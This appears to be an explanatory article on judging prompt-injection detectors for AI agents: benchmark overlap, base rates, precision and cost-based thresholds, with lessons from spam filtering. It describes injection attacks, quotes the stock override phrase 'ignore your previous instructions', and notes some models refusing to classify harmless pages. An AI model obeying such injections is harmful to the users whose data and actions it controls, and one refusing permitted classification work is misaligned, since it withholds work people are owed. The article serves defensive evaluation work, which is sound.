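The explanation fits these two detectors well, but they were the only ones with enough published data to audit, and searching for exact copies misses paraphrases. It is harder to apply to Prismor, which caught 72.2% of AgentDojo's injections even though its developers trained it on prompts. Liu suggests that AgentDojo's attacks are so blunt ("ignore your previous instructions") that they read like direct prompts. That is plausible, but Liu proposed it after seeing the result. Wolf Defender's developers evaluated it on attacks from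 AgentDojo and haven't published its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much any overlap between the two contributed to its 73.8% score.

The Llama judge, at least, cannot have memorised AgentDojo, because its training data ends six months before AgentDojo came out. But its 55.3% detection rate is uncertain because one per cent of 585 harmless outputs is only about six, so a few unusual ones determine the threshold. The 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 75%.

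### Format and the attacker's goal

Some false alarms come from formatting. AgentDojo returns records with a field name before each value. When Liu removed the names, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate stayed at about 74%. Sheltron takes a label for the source of each text, and labelling τ-bench's outputs "tool_result" instead of "other" cut Sheltron's false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. Such changes are well worth making for a company, since they take almost no effort. But they didn't make a poor detector good. Even without the field names, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

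Detection also depends on what the injection tries to make the model do. All of AgentDojo's attacks try to trigger an action, such as sending money. Some of BIPIA's only try to make the model do an unrelated harmless task, and only PIGuard caught more than 39% of those. The Qwen judge caught 69% and 61% of BIPIA's two groups of code attacks, but only 1% of the injections that change how the agent answers the user, for example by making it reply in Base64, a text encoding. Liu had asked the judge about actions and tasks that the user didn't request, so it may have missed changes to the agent's answers partly because the prompt didn't cover them.

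Real tool outputs are messier than those in either benchmark, and Liu expects the exact rates to differ in deployment. Injecting the attacks into product names may have favoured some detectors, and the study leaves out commercial services. Because all the attacks were public and fixed in advance, Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds on what the detectors would achieve against an attacker trying to evade them. The false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker.

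### Leaving out a whole dataset

Liu tested existing detectors, while Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained new ones to measure how much a typical score depends on testing with datasets used in training. The study used 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets, which covered jailbreaks and harmful requests as well as injections. Its classifiers were linear probes, which take the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text, multiply each by a learned weight and add up the results, much as a spam filter adds up scores for words.

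Researchers usually test such a classifier with cross-validation. They shuffle all the texts together, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. Each dataset then has texts in both training and testing. Fomin instead trains on all the datasets but one and tests on the one left out. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

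Results for individual datasets varied much more. The first column below gives results on each dataset's official test texts when the training data included other texts from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | harmless business email | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
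| Jayavibhav | attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| SafeGuard | attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row matters most for an office assistant. Every Enron email counts as harmless, so every error is a false positive. The false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the classifier had not trained on Enron email. The SafeGuard result barely changed by comparison, so a buyer can't correct a published score by subtracting a standard number of points.

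One likely reason for the drop is that most of these datasets contain either only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier can label a text correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the source of each text, and it was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing.

Fomin also looked for individual shortcuts. A tool called a sparse autoencoder converts the model's internal numbers into features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable pattern. For each feature, Fomin compared its weight in the full classifier with its weight after a dataset was left out:

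retention = the smallest value, over all left-out datasets, of (weight without that dataset / weight with all datasets)

Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if removing any one dataset cuts its weight by more than half. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for the larger Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary, and other reasonable cut-offs give between 14% and 56% for Llama. Removing Llama's 14 shortcut features lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. None of seven standard remedies eliminated the drop, which appeared with every model for which Fomin ran both tests.

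### How spam researchers tested filters on private mail

Spam researchers had the same problem twenty years earlier, and real mail was even harder to obtain than real tool outputs. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman note that few people would let anyone publish their email, and that those who would are hardly typical. The spam track of TREC, a US-government-supported series of evaluations of text-processing systems, solved this by sending the filters to people who held private mail. Cormack and Lynam explain in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* that twelve groups submitted 44 filters, and the owners of three private mail collections ran them without showing the researchers the messages.

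Each filter received the messages one at a time in order of arrival. It had to classify each message before learning the correct answer, which it could then use to improve. It therefore never trained on mail newer than the message it was classifying, as can happen when researchers shuffle old and new mail together. Real users don't correct their filters immediately, so Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* also reports a test in which the answers came several days late. In that test, the chance that one of the best filters would rate a random spam message as less likely to be spam than a random legitimate one rose from 0.05% to 0.17% on the English public mail.

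TREC also needed mail that it could share. Cormack and Lynam started with 43,000 messages from Enron, which a federal investigation had made public, and added about 50,000 recent spam messages. A filter could have separated the two by date or mail server without learning anything about spam. The organisers therefore rewrote the spam to look as if it had reached Enron's server in 2001 and 2002, and replaced the recipients' names with those of Enron employees. Then they trained two filters on the result and checked the filters' word lists for clues that still identified the added messages. They found and removed a few, such as incorrect daylight saving time. *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* avoided the problem by including all 75,419 messages that reached one server in three months.

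The labels on the test mail needed as much care as the mail itself. One of the private mailboxes belonged to a "Mr. X", who had reported his spam filter's mistakes as he noticed them. He missed 421 spam messages, so they were labeled legitimate, along with about 9,000 messages that really were legitimate. A filter that caught the 421 would have appeared to produce 421 false positives, enough to raise the best filters' false-positive rates more than tenfold. Cormack and Lynam found these errors by running several filters and rechecking every message where a filter disagreed with the label.

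Results on the artificial public collection differed from those on private mail no more than results differed between one private mailbox and another, though Cormack and Lynam had expected a large difference. Out of roughly fifty filters, the one with the best AUC on the Enron collection came seventh, second and first in the three private mailboxes. PIGuard, by contrast, fell from first on BIPIA to thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. This is probably partly because TREC's filters kept learning from each mailbox, while most injection classifiers are shipped with fixed weights.

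Even in TREC, a good ranking did not guarantee a particular detection rate. The same top filter missed 0.3% of the spam in Mr. X's mailbox, with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, and 11.7% of the spam in another mailbox, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

The office-assistant company could copy TREC's arrangement by running a vendor's classifier on its own recorded tool outputs, without the outputs leaving its systems. Unlike Liu's replayed outputs, the recorded ones may contain real injections, so someone would have to read the flagged items before counting them as false alarms.

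### Questions to ask about a score

A buyer can send the vendor four questions about any advertised detection rate.

1. **Which inputs did the test use?** The answer should describe the kind of text, its format and its length. For the office assistant, a useful test would include calendar records and search results exactly as the tools return them.

2. **Which attacks did it include?** Ask what they tried to achieve and how many there were of each kind. Fomin found that Prompt Guard 2, with one threshold and 0.4% false positives, caught 100% of password-extraction attempts and 37.3% of indirect injections. A vendor could get almost any combined rate between those two by changing the mix.

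3. **How much does the test overlap with the training data?** "Held-out" may mean that the vendor held out some texts from each dataset or that it held out entire datasets, and the second is a much harder test. If the vendor won't disclose its training data, the buyer's own tool outputs are the safest test, since the vendor is unlikely to have trained on them.

4. **What was the false-positive rate, and on which harmless items?** Both rates must come from the same threshold and, for a judge, the same prompt. Fomin tried four prompts with one Llama judge, and its detection of indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt that reached 93% told the model to act as a security analyst, and it also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

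## Work out how many alarms will be real

Suppose a vendor has good answers to all four questions, and the classifier does catch 99% of injections and flag only 1% of harmless outputs in the office assistant's own traffic. Only about one in a hundred of its alarms would be real, far fewer than most people would expect, because attacks are rare, which neither rate measures.

### From two rates to precision

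The assistant's tools return 1,000,000 outputs a day, and 100 of them contain an injection. The classifier catches 99 of those. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 outputs, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,098 flagged outputs, 99 contain injections, so precision is 0.98%.

Bayes' theorem gives the general formula:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / [base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

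With the detection rate fixed at 99%, it gives these results for a million outputs:

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 1 in 2, as with spam | 1% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

A higher detection rate would hardly improve precision. A classifier that caught every injection would raise one more real alarm a day, increasing precision from 0.98% to 0.99%.

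It is easier to see why when the formula is in odds:

odds that an alarm is real = odds before the alarm × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

An alarm from this classifier multiplies the odds of an injection by 99. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so they rise only to 1 to 101. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate, here 1 in 10,000.

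Few published tests are big enough to show that a classifier is that good. A vendor would have to run about 30,000 harmless outputs through the classifier without a false alarm to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000. Horizon-Labs' detector raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but with the same confidence, that result rules out only rates above 0.9%.

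*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) raises the base-rate problem for injection detectors and therefore compares them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the paper's own detector caught 65.3% of the injections in its benchmark, and Meta's Prompt Guard caught 9.4%. In the office assistant, the paper's detector would produce 65 real alarms and 1,000 false ones at the same rates. Its precision would be 6.1%, six times that of the advertised classifier, although it would miss about a third of the attacks.

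If the software drops flagged outputs automatically, nobody has to read 10,000 alarms, but users still lose the outputs. With 20 outputs per task and a 1% false positive rate, about 18% of harmless tasks would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^20), or fewer if the false alarms cluster in certain tasks.

### What a score of 0.99 means

Some products show the score, and a user who sees 0.99 will probably read it as a 99% chance of an attack. That may be right for the classifier's training data. If the developers trained it on equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, the classifier starts from even odds, as Graham's spam filter did, so a score of 0.99, or 4.6 in log-odds, comes entirely from the text.

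In the office assistant, the log-odds that an output is an attack are −9.2 before the classifier reads it, the natural logarithm of 1/9,999. Adding the score's log-odds of 4.6 gives −4.6, a probability of about 1%. An output would need a score of 0.9999 to have an even chance of being an attack.

The correction subtracts the same amount from every output, so it doesn't change how the outputs rank or how many attacks the classifier catches at a given false-positive rate. It works only if the scores were accurate probabilities on the balanced data, which is often doubtful. A prompted judge is harder to correct because nobody knows what base rate its confidence reflects.

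### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of this problem in computer security. It starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Somebody who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, which Axelsson found surprising. The office assistant's numbers are the same.

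Intrusion detectors search a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. He guessed that there would be one or two attempted intrusions a day and, based on an earlier study, that each would affect about ten records. Grouping the records into tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions.

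Even a detector that catches both intrusions needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 to be useful. At that rate, it raises one false alarm a day, and two alarms in three are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share of alarms that are real falls slightly, to 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms for every two real ones, and Axelsson writes that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

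The claim about people has weaker support than the arithmetic, because Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

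Axelsson also considered cases where the detector raises no alarm. When attacks are rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, even with a poor detector. If the office assistant's classifier caught only half of the injections, more than 99.99% of the outputs it passed would still be harmless. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, even though 99.99% of the outputs were harmless before screening.

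### How often injections turn up

Spam filters had a much easier base rate. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman put spam at about 10% of email in 1998 and as much as 80% in 2007. At those rates, a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate email would have had a precision of 92% in 1998 and up to 99.7% in 2007.

Injections are far rarer in the places where researchers have counted them. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 web pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about 8 per million. Those pages were on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts. Of all the injections the researchers confirmed, including those from two smaller sources, only 13 tried to extract data. Google also searched an archive with 2 to 3 billion pages in each monthly snapshot, but published how much malicious injections had grown, not how common they were. Security companies tend to publish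 individual cases. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, for example, describes ten that the company found on live sites by searching for stock phrases. A base rate can't be calculated from such a list without the number of pages searched.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) studied GitHub, where coding agents read bug reports and proposed changes that anyone can submit. They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 2,281 items with hidden text meant for an AI, or 16 per million. Two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, about one in every 3.3 million items searched. This count excludes attacks written in visible text.

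Résumés have the highest rate. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports hidden text meant to influence automated screening in about 1% of 196,682 résumés from a recruitment company. More than 90% of these cases contained only keywords, such as skills in white type, and some dated from 2019, before companies used language models for screening. Hidden instructions appeared in roughly one résumé in 1,400.

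The last column below applies the advertised rates, 99% detection and 1% false positives, to each of these frequencies.

| What the frequency refers to | Frequency | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden attacks in GitHub items | 1 in 3.3 million | 0.003% |
| Web pages with an injection | 1 in 124,000 | 0.08% |
| Office assistant (assumed) | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Résumés with hidden instructions | 1 in 1,400 | 6.5% |
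| Résumés with any hidden manipulation | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| Spam in 1998 | 1 in 10 | 92% |
| Spam in 2007 | up to 8 in 10 | 99.7% |

The frequencies are uncertain, and some are probably too low because the searches missed well-disguised injections. But the true rate on the web would have to be more than a thousand times higher than estimated for half of this classifier's alarms to be real.

The same studies show low precision in practice. Nakibly and Babo had two language models screen the hidden text, with the second checking what the first had flagged. After they removed text that came from projects' own templates, 1,019 items were still labeled "attack". They read all of them and found 32 attacks, a precision of 3%. Another 101 were projects' notes to their own agents, whose commanding tone resembles that of an attack. Keyword searches were only slightly more precise, at about 6%. In a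 trial on one month of GitHub text, 116 of 123 candidates were false alarms, including 29 security reports or discussions that quoted an injection.

Zhang and colleagues tested three existing detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated. DataSentinel caught 87 but also flagged more than 9,000 of the 9,900 clean ones. Prompt Guard caught 5 and raised 6 false alarms. Its false-positive rate was therefore only 0.06%, and still more than half of its alarms were false. (Its low detection rate is less surprising, since most of these résumés contained no instructions.)

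### The alarms of a deployed classifier

None of these frequencies describes what an agent reads while it works for users. The closest data come from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University. The researchers started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, or some 1,560 a day. The researchers added a daily sample of pages that matched keyword patterns and had 1,092,957 pages after removing duplicates.

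Then GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judged every page twice. The researchers kept a page if it got at least four of the six votes for containing an instruction meant to redirect an agent from its task. That left 58,036 pages, or 5.3%.

This sets a ceiling on the classifier's precision. Even if all 58,036 pages had come from the classifier alone, only about one in ten of the pages it flagged would have contained an injection. The keyword search presumably contributed some, which would make the real figure lower. The ceiling applies to distinct pages, and it could be higher for all alarms if many of the removed duplicates were copies of injected pages.

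The ceiling also depends on the vote, which has its own base-rate problem. The vote classed about a million pages as harmless. If it also wrongly counted just 2% of harmless pages as injections, those pages would make up more than a third of the 58,036. The vote could also have rejected real injections, in which case the classifier was better than it looks.

These numbers aren't enough to calculate a detection rate, because nobody checked the pages that neither the classifier nor the keywords had picked out. They also don't include the total number of pages the agent read, which is needed to calculate a base rate or a false-positive rate. A precision of 10% could come from an excellent classifier when attacks are very rare or from a mediocre one when they are fairly common.

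### Frontier models and a small detector on the same pages

Chen and colleagues built a labelled dataset from the surviving injections by pairing each injected page with an otherwise identical clean page. They used 9,175 pairs to test detectors, including leading general-purpose models prompted to prefer "safe" unless a page was clearly malicious. They also trained their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 other pairs.

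Half of the test pages contain an injection, so the detection rate follows from the published accuracy and false-positive rate. The table applies the results for HTML pages to the office assistant's million outputs. Claude Opus 5.5 refused some pages, so its detection rate is approximate.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
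| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 20.99% | 98 | 210,000 | 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.32% | 97 | 143,000 | 0.07% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.03% | 80 | 40,000 | 0.2% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% | 1.35% | 98 | 13,500 | 0.7% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 97.2% | 0.83% | 97 | 8,300 | 1.2% |

On the test, 98.6% of BrowseSafe-Guard's alarms on HTML were real. If 1 in 10,000 inputs contained an injection, and its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only 0.7% of its alarms would be real. It is still clearly the best of the detectors compared here, despite being small, and raises about a tenth as many false alarms as GPT-6 Astra.

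However, its results depend on the page's format. When the researchers converted the pages to Markdown, a plain-text format that many agents read, the false-positive rate rose to 7.40%, which would make precision 0.13%. The stricter threshold brought that rate back to 0.88%, but detection fell from about 94% to 84%.

Refusals are another source of false alarms. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 18% of the clean HTML pages. Its false-positive rate was 6.5% on the pages it classified and 23.6% if a refusal counts as an alarm, as it might in a cautious deployment.

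Every clean page is the twin of an injected page, so the clean pages aren't a random sample of what an agent reads, and these rates could be too high or too low for ordinary browsing. BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection. Fomin's classifiers raised many more false alarms on business email when they hadn't been trained on any, and BrowseSafe-Guard could do the same on an office assistant's calendar entries.

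### Whose base rate?

Attacks on GitHub are spread unevenly, so a vendor could rightly object that nobody is attacked at the average rate. Of the 43 attacks Nakibly and Babo found there, 19 targeted projects of six large companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Four targeted one Google project, gemini-cli. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and the last of those four attacks was number 28,901. That makes at least one attack per 7,200 items, more than 450 times the average for GitHub.

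Even for gemini-cli, only about 1.4% of the advertised classifier's alarms would be real. Gemini-cli also stands out partly because it was picked after the fact as the most heavily attacked project.

Concentration matters more when an attacker floods one target. Suppose all 100 of the day's injections go to a single customer of the office assistant, who accounts for 1% of its traffic. That customer's 10,000 outputs have a base rate of 1%, and the classifier raises 99 real alarms and 99 false ones. The other customers get only false alarms, 9,900 in total. The company's average precision is still 0.98%, but precision is 50% for the targeted customer and zero for the others.

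The victim doesn't know in advance that the base rate has gone up. A cluster of alarms at one customer would be a clue, but a single well-made email produces no cluster. That customer's base rate for the day is 1 in 10,000, and if the classifier flags the email, the one real alarm arrives with about 100 false ones.

Differences between channels are easier to use, because the company can see where each output comes from. Strangers can write emails and web pages, but a calendar tool's confirmation of a booking may contain no outside text. Jacob and colleagues make a similar distinction for companies that screen all requests to a model. They treat ordinary chat as free of injections, since users are unlikely to attack themselves, so they count every alarm there as false. Precision can therefore differ between channels, which a single figure for all of them would not show.

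The company can estimate its precision without knowing its base rate by reading a random sample of alarms from each channel and counting the real ones. At the assumed rates, a sample of 500 alarms from the whole system would include about five attacks, which is enough to tell a precision of 1% from 10%, but not from 2%.

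## Set the threshold by what each error costs

An alarm with a 1% chance of being real is still worth acting on if a missed attack would do more than about a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm. For email users, though, losing a good message is usually worse than seeing a piece of spam. The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm each error does, which detection rates don't measure.

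### The rule for flagging an item

Suppose an item has probability p of being an attack. Flagging it does harm only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fa, where C_fa is the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through does harm only if it is an attack, so the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_fa, which rearranges to:

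flag when p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other. Graham thought that for most users, missing a legitimate email was "an order of magnitude worse" than receiving spam. At ten to one, the rule gives a threshold of 10/11, or 0.91, close to the 0.9 that Graham used. The 0.999 threshold of Sahami and colleagues implies that losing a good message is as bad as reading 999 junk messages. If the scores from OpenAI's injection check were accurate probabilities, its example threshold of 0.7 would suit only a company that considers a false alarm more than twice as bad as a missed injection.

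The rule works only with accurate probabilities, and classifiers seldom produce them. At a threshold of 0.999, fewer than one flagged message in 1,000 should be legitimate, but in the week of real mail that Sahami and colleagues tested, three of the 39 flagged messages were. Jacob and colleagues set the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard to the same threshold, and it still flagged 1.8% of harmless items. They had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to get close to 1%. A company is therefore better off counting both kinds of error on its own labelled data at several thresholds and choosing the threshold with the lowest total cost.

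### Why spam filters let some spam through

Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* explains why losing good mail was the worse error. A spam message in the inbox is a slight irritation, but a filter that deletes mail at the server can discard an important message without a trace. The paper also cites Ken Schneider of the filtering company BrightMail, who argued that even a few lost messages defeat the purpose of a filter, because users then have to search the spam folder for them.

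In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) treats false positives as "more like bugs" than as a measure of performance. His filter had misclassified five of about 7,740 legitimate emails. One was a message from Egypt written entirely in capitals, which looked like a Nigerian scam because the latest version of the filter counted each capitalised word as separate evidence. Raising the threshold might have saved that message but would also have let more spam through, while correcting how the filter handles capitals doesn't require that trade-off.

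Most researchers knew that the two kinds of error did unequal harm but more or less guessed the ratio. Fawcett notes that a 2003 data-mining competition capped filters' false-positive rate at 1% and that its organisers didn't explain the figure. Only the user knows how much harm losing a message would do, so Fawcett wanted users to be able to specify roughly how harmful each error is.

Even with fixed costs, the best filter can change from day to day. Fawcett took a month of email from one user, Kristian Eide, in which the daily share of spam ranged from 0.32 to 0.9. To see how much this matters, Fawcett used a cost function from earlier work:

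cost share of misses = (spam share × C_miss) / (spam share × C_miss + legitimate share × C_fa)

The function gives the fraction of the total cost that would come from missed spam if a filter got every message wrong. Avoiding false alarms matters most when the value is near 0, and catching spam matters most when it is near 1. At a cost ratio of ten to one, daily variation in Eide's mail alone moved the value between 0.04 and 0.47, nearly half of its possible range. The better of two filters on one day could easily have been the worse one on another.

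The threshold should also change with the share of spam. Graham's filter starts from even odds because that share varied too much, even from hour to hour, to be useful. If blocking a legitimate email is ten times as bad as letting a spam through, such a filter should use a threshold of 0.96 on a day when 32% of email is spam and 0.53 on a day when 90% is.

### Google's phishing classifier

A company can also build a system around a very low false-positive rate from the start. *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010) describes the classifier that maintained Google's phishing blacklist, which Firefox, Chrome and Safari used to warn their users. The classifier examined millions of pages a day, mostly from links in spam, and usually added pages to the blacklist without human review.

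They tested it on 1.5 million pages from the first two weeks of August 2009, of which 1.1% were phishing. It caught 15,585 of the 16,967 phishing pages, or 91.9%, and flagged 166 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. Almost 99% of the pages it flagged were therefore phishing. At the 1% false-positive rate that injection vendors usually quote, it would have flagged about 15,000 harmless pages, nearly as many as the phishing pages it caught.

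Google could use a threshold of only 0.5 because it trained the classifier on traffic with a realistic share of phishing, so the scores already reflected how rare phishing was. The exact threshold also mattered little, because in cross-validation over 99.9% of harmless pages scored below 0.1 and 90% of phishing pages scored above 0.9.

Some false alarms would have done much more harm than others. Blocking a bank's real website would affect many people, so the system skipped 2,778 well-known sites, and a person checked any other popular page before it went on the blacklist. The harm from misses was somewhat limited because the more people a phishing page reached, the more likely somebody was to report it.

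The test probably overstates the classifier's accuracy a little. Its labels came from Google's own blacklist as it stood ten days after the last page arrived. A phishing page that nobody had found by then counted as harmless, and a harmless page that Google had wrongly blacklisted counted as phishing unless somebody had complained.

### False alarms over a whole task

A missed injection can do far more damage than a spam message, and often nobody is there to report it. If forwarding a company's confidential mail to a stranger costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, the rule says to flag anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being an attack. But false alarms add up over a task. With 20 outputs per task and independent errors, these are the shares of harmless tasks that get at least one:

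| False-positive rate per output | Harmless tasks affected |
|---|---|
| 7% | 77% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |

Errors are rarely independent, because the outputs of one task often come from the same tool and share the same wording. Dingeto, in *Detection Isn't the Hard Part*, gives examples from StackOne, which sells software that connects agents to business systems. An early version of its injection classifier flagged about 7% of harmless records from personnel, recruitment and sales systems. The triggers included "restrictAbsenceEdit", a setting name in the personnel system Workday, and "Delete Test Field", an administrator's label.

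An agent that reads ten records with that setting could get ten false alarms in one task, while an agent that reads only email gets none. Because false alarms cluster this way, they affect a smaller share of tasks than the table suggests, as happened with PIGuard in Liu's test. If each task's outputs were either all flagged or all passed, a 1% false-positive rate would affect only 1% of tasks. But a user whose task stops because of a field name will probably see it stop again on the next attempt.

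StackOne reduced its false alarms without relying on the threshold. Retraining the classifier on harmless text that resembles commands lowered the rate to 1.7%, and then adding a small filter that skips fields such as ID numbers and timestamps lowered it to 0.2%. If each task has 20 outputs and errors are independent, false alarms would affect 4% of tasks instead of 77%. The false-alarm rates are the company's own figures, and Dingeto gives no detection rates alongside them, so it is unclear whether the changes also made the classifier miss more attacks.

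### How much detection survives

Detectors catch far fewer injections when they must keep false alarms rare. Jacob and colleagues tested their detector, PromptShield, at four false-positive rates. The table applies their results to the office assistant's million outputs a day, 100 of which contain injections. The last three columns give the daily weighted total of both errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10, 100 or 1,000.

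| False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Misses | Cost, miss = 10 | Cost, miss = 100 | Cost, miss = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 9,999 | 5 | 10,100 | 10,500 | 15,200 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 5,000 | 12 | 5,100 | 6,200 | 17,200 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 1,000 | 35 | 1,350 | 4,500 | 35,700 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 500 | 52 | 1,020 | 5,700 | 53,000 |
| No classifier | 0% | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

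If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the company should accept 10,000 false alarms a day. If a miss costs 100 times as much, the company should choose the 0.1% setting, although the detector then misses a third of the attacks. If it costs ten times as much, the company would do slightly better to switch the detector off.

The cost of a miss here is an average over all the injections that get through, including those the agent ignores. Suppose a false alarm costs a company $1 in lost time, a successful attack costs it $100,000, and the agent obeys one in 100 missed injections. The average miss then costs $1,000, which corresponds to the last column. If a better agent obeyed only one in 1,000, the average would fall to $100, and the company should switch from the 1% setting to the 0.1% setting.

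Detection rates at these thresholds could well be lower in practice. Jacob and colleagues chose them using the test data, which they say in retrospect they should not have done. The test had about 24,000 items, so at most a dozen false alarms determined the 0.05% threshold. It also left out tool calls, which make up most of what an agent's classifier has to screen.

Model size made a big difference. The results above come from a version with 8 billion parameters. A version with 184 million, closer in size to Prompt Guard, caught 43.2% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% and 31.5% at 0.1%. PromptShield's training data includes ordinary chat so that it can screen everything sent to a model. When Jacob and colleagues removed the chat, detection on text from applications rose from 53.7% to 70.9% at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. A company that screens only tool outputs may therefore do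 better with a detector trained without chat data.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared many kinds of detector at fixed false-positive rates on four sets of prompts. These are the detection rates of one of the stronger ones, based on the language model DeBERTa:

| Test prompts | At 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same sources as the training data | 74% | 94% | 97% |
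| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 34% | 52% | 59% |
| Injections and harmless text with trigger words | 35% | 60% | 64% |
| A separate injection benchmark | 10% | 29% | 45% |

On new sources, the detectors missed at least a third of the attacks even at a 10% false-positive rate, which would affect nearly nine in ten of the office assistant's tasks. The detectors had only 694 training prompts, so a commercial product might do much better. The top row is also imprecise because it is based on only 40 harmless prompts, so a rate of 1% or less means no false alarms.

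The choice of threshold can change which detector is best. On the third set, a simple model based on word counts classified 81% of prompts correctly at its normal threshold, compared with 75% for DeBERTa. At a 1% false-positive rate, DeBERTa caught 35% of the attacks and the simple model caught 23%. A buyer who expects to run a detector at a low false-positive rate should compare products at that rate and ignore their overall accuracy.

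### Harmless text with suspicious words

The harmless prompts in that third set come from NotInject, a test by the developers of PIGuard. All of its prompts are harmless but contain words that are common in injections, such as "ignore" and "system". A detector that has learned to react to those words instead of the text's purpose will flag many of them.

Akinrele and Gowda tested ProtectAI v2 on 339 of these prompts mixed with 339 attacks. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, it caught only one attack (0.3%). On the separate injection benchmark, it caught 33% at the same false-positive rate. The two sets contained different attacks, but much of the gap is probably due to the harmless prompts, because their trigger words raise their scores into the same range as the attacks' scores.

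Few companies handle text that consists entirely of trigger words, so the rates on NotInject don't predict the rates on ordinary traffic. They are more relevant to some customers, such as a software company whose office assistant reads build logs full of "kill", "delete" and "ignore". That customer could get many more false alarms than average.

### What to do with a flagged item

The harm from a false alarm depends largely on what the software does next. Sending a legitimate message to a spam folder does little harm because the user can still find it. Fawcett considered false positives much more tolerable there than with permanent deletion. But Graham noted that the better the filter, the less often people look in the folder. In one month, his filter caught about 1,750 spam messages and three legitimate ones, two of which were newsletters. Hardly anyone would read through all of that to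 find three emails.

An agent that drops a flagged output has no equivalent of a spam folder unless its developers build one. If the output was a harmless email with a meeting request, the agent doesn't draft a reply, and the user may never find out why. That is close to deleting mail at the server. Removing only the suspicious passage does less harm if the rest of the email is enough for the task. Stopping the task loses more time than dropping an output, but the user knows something went wrong.

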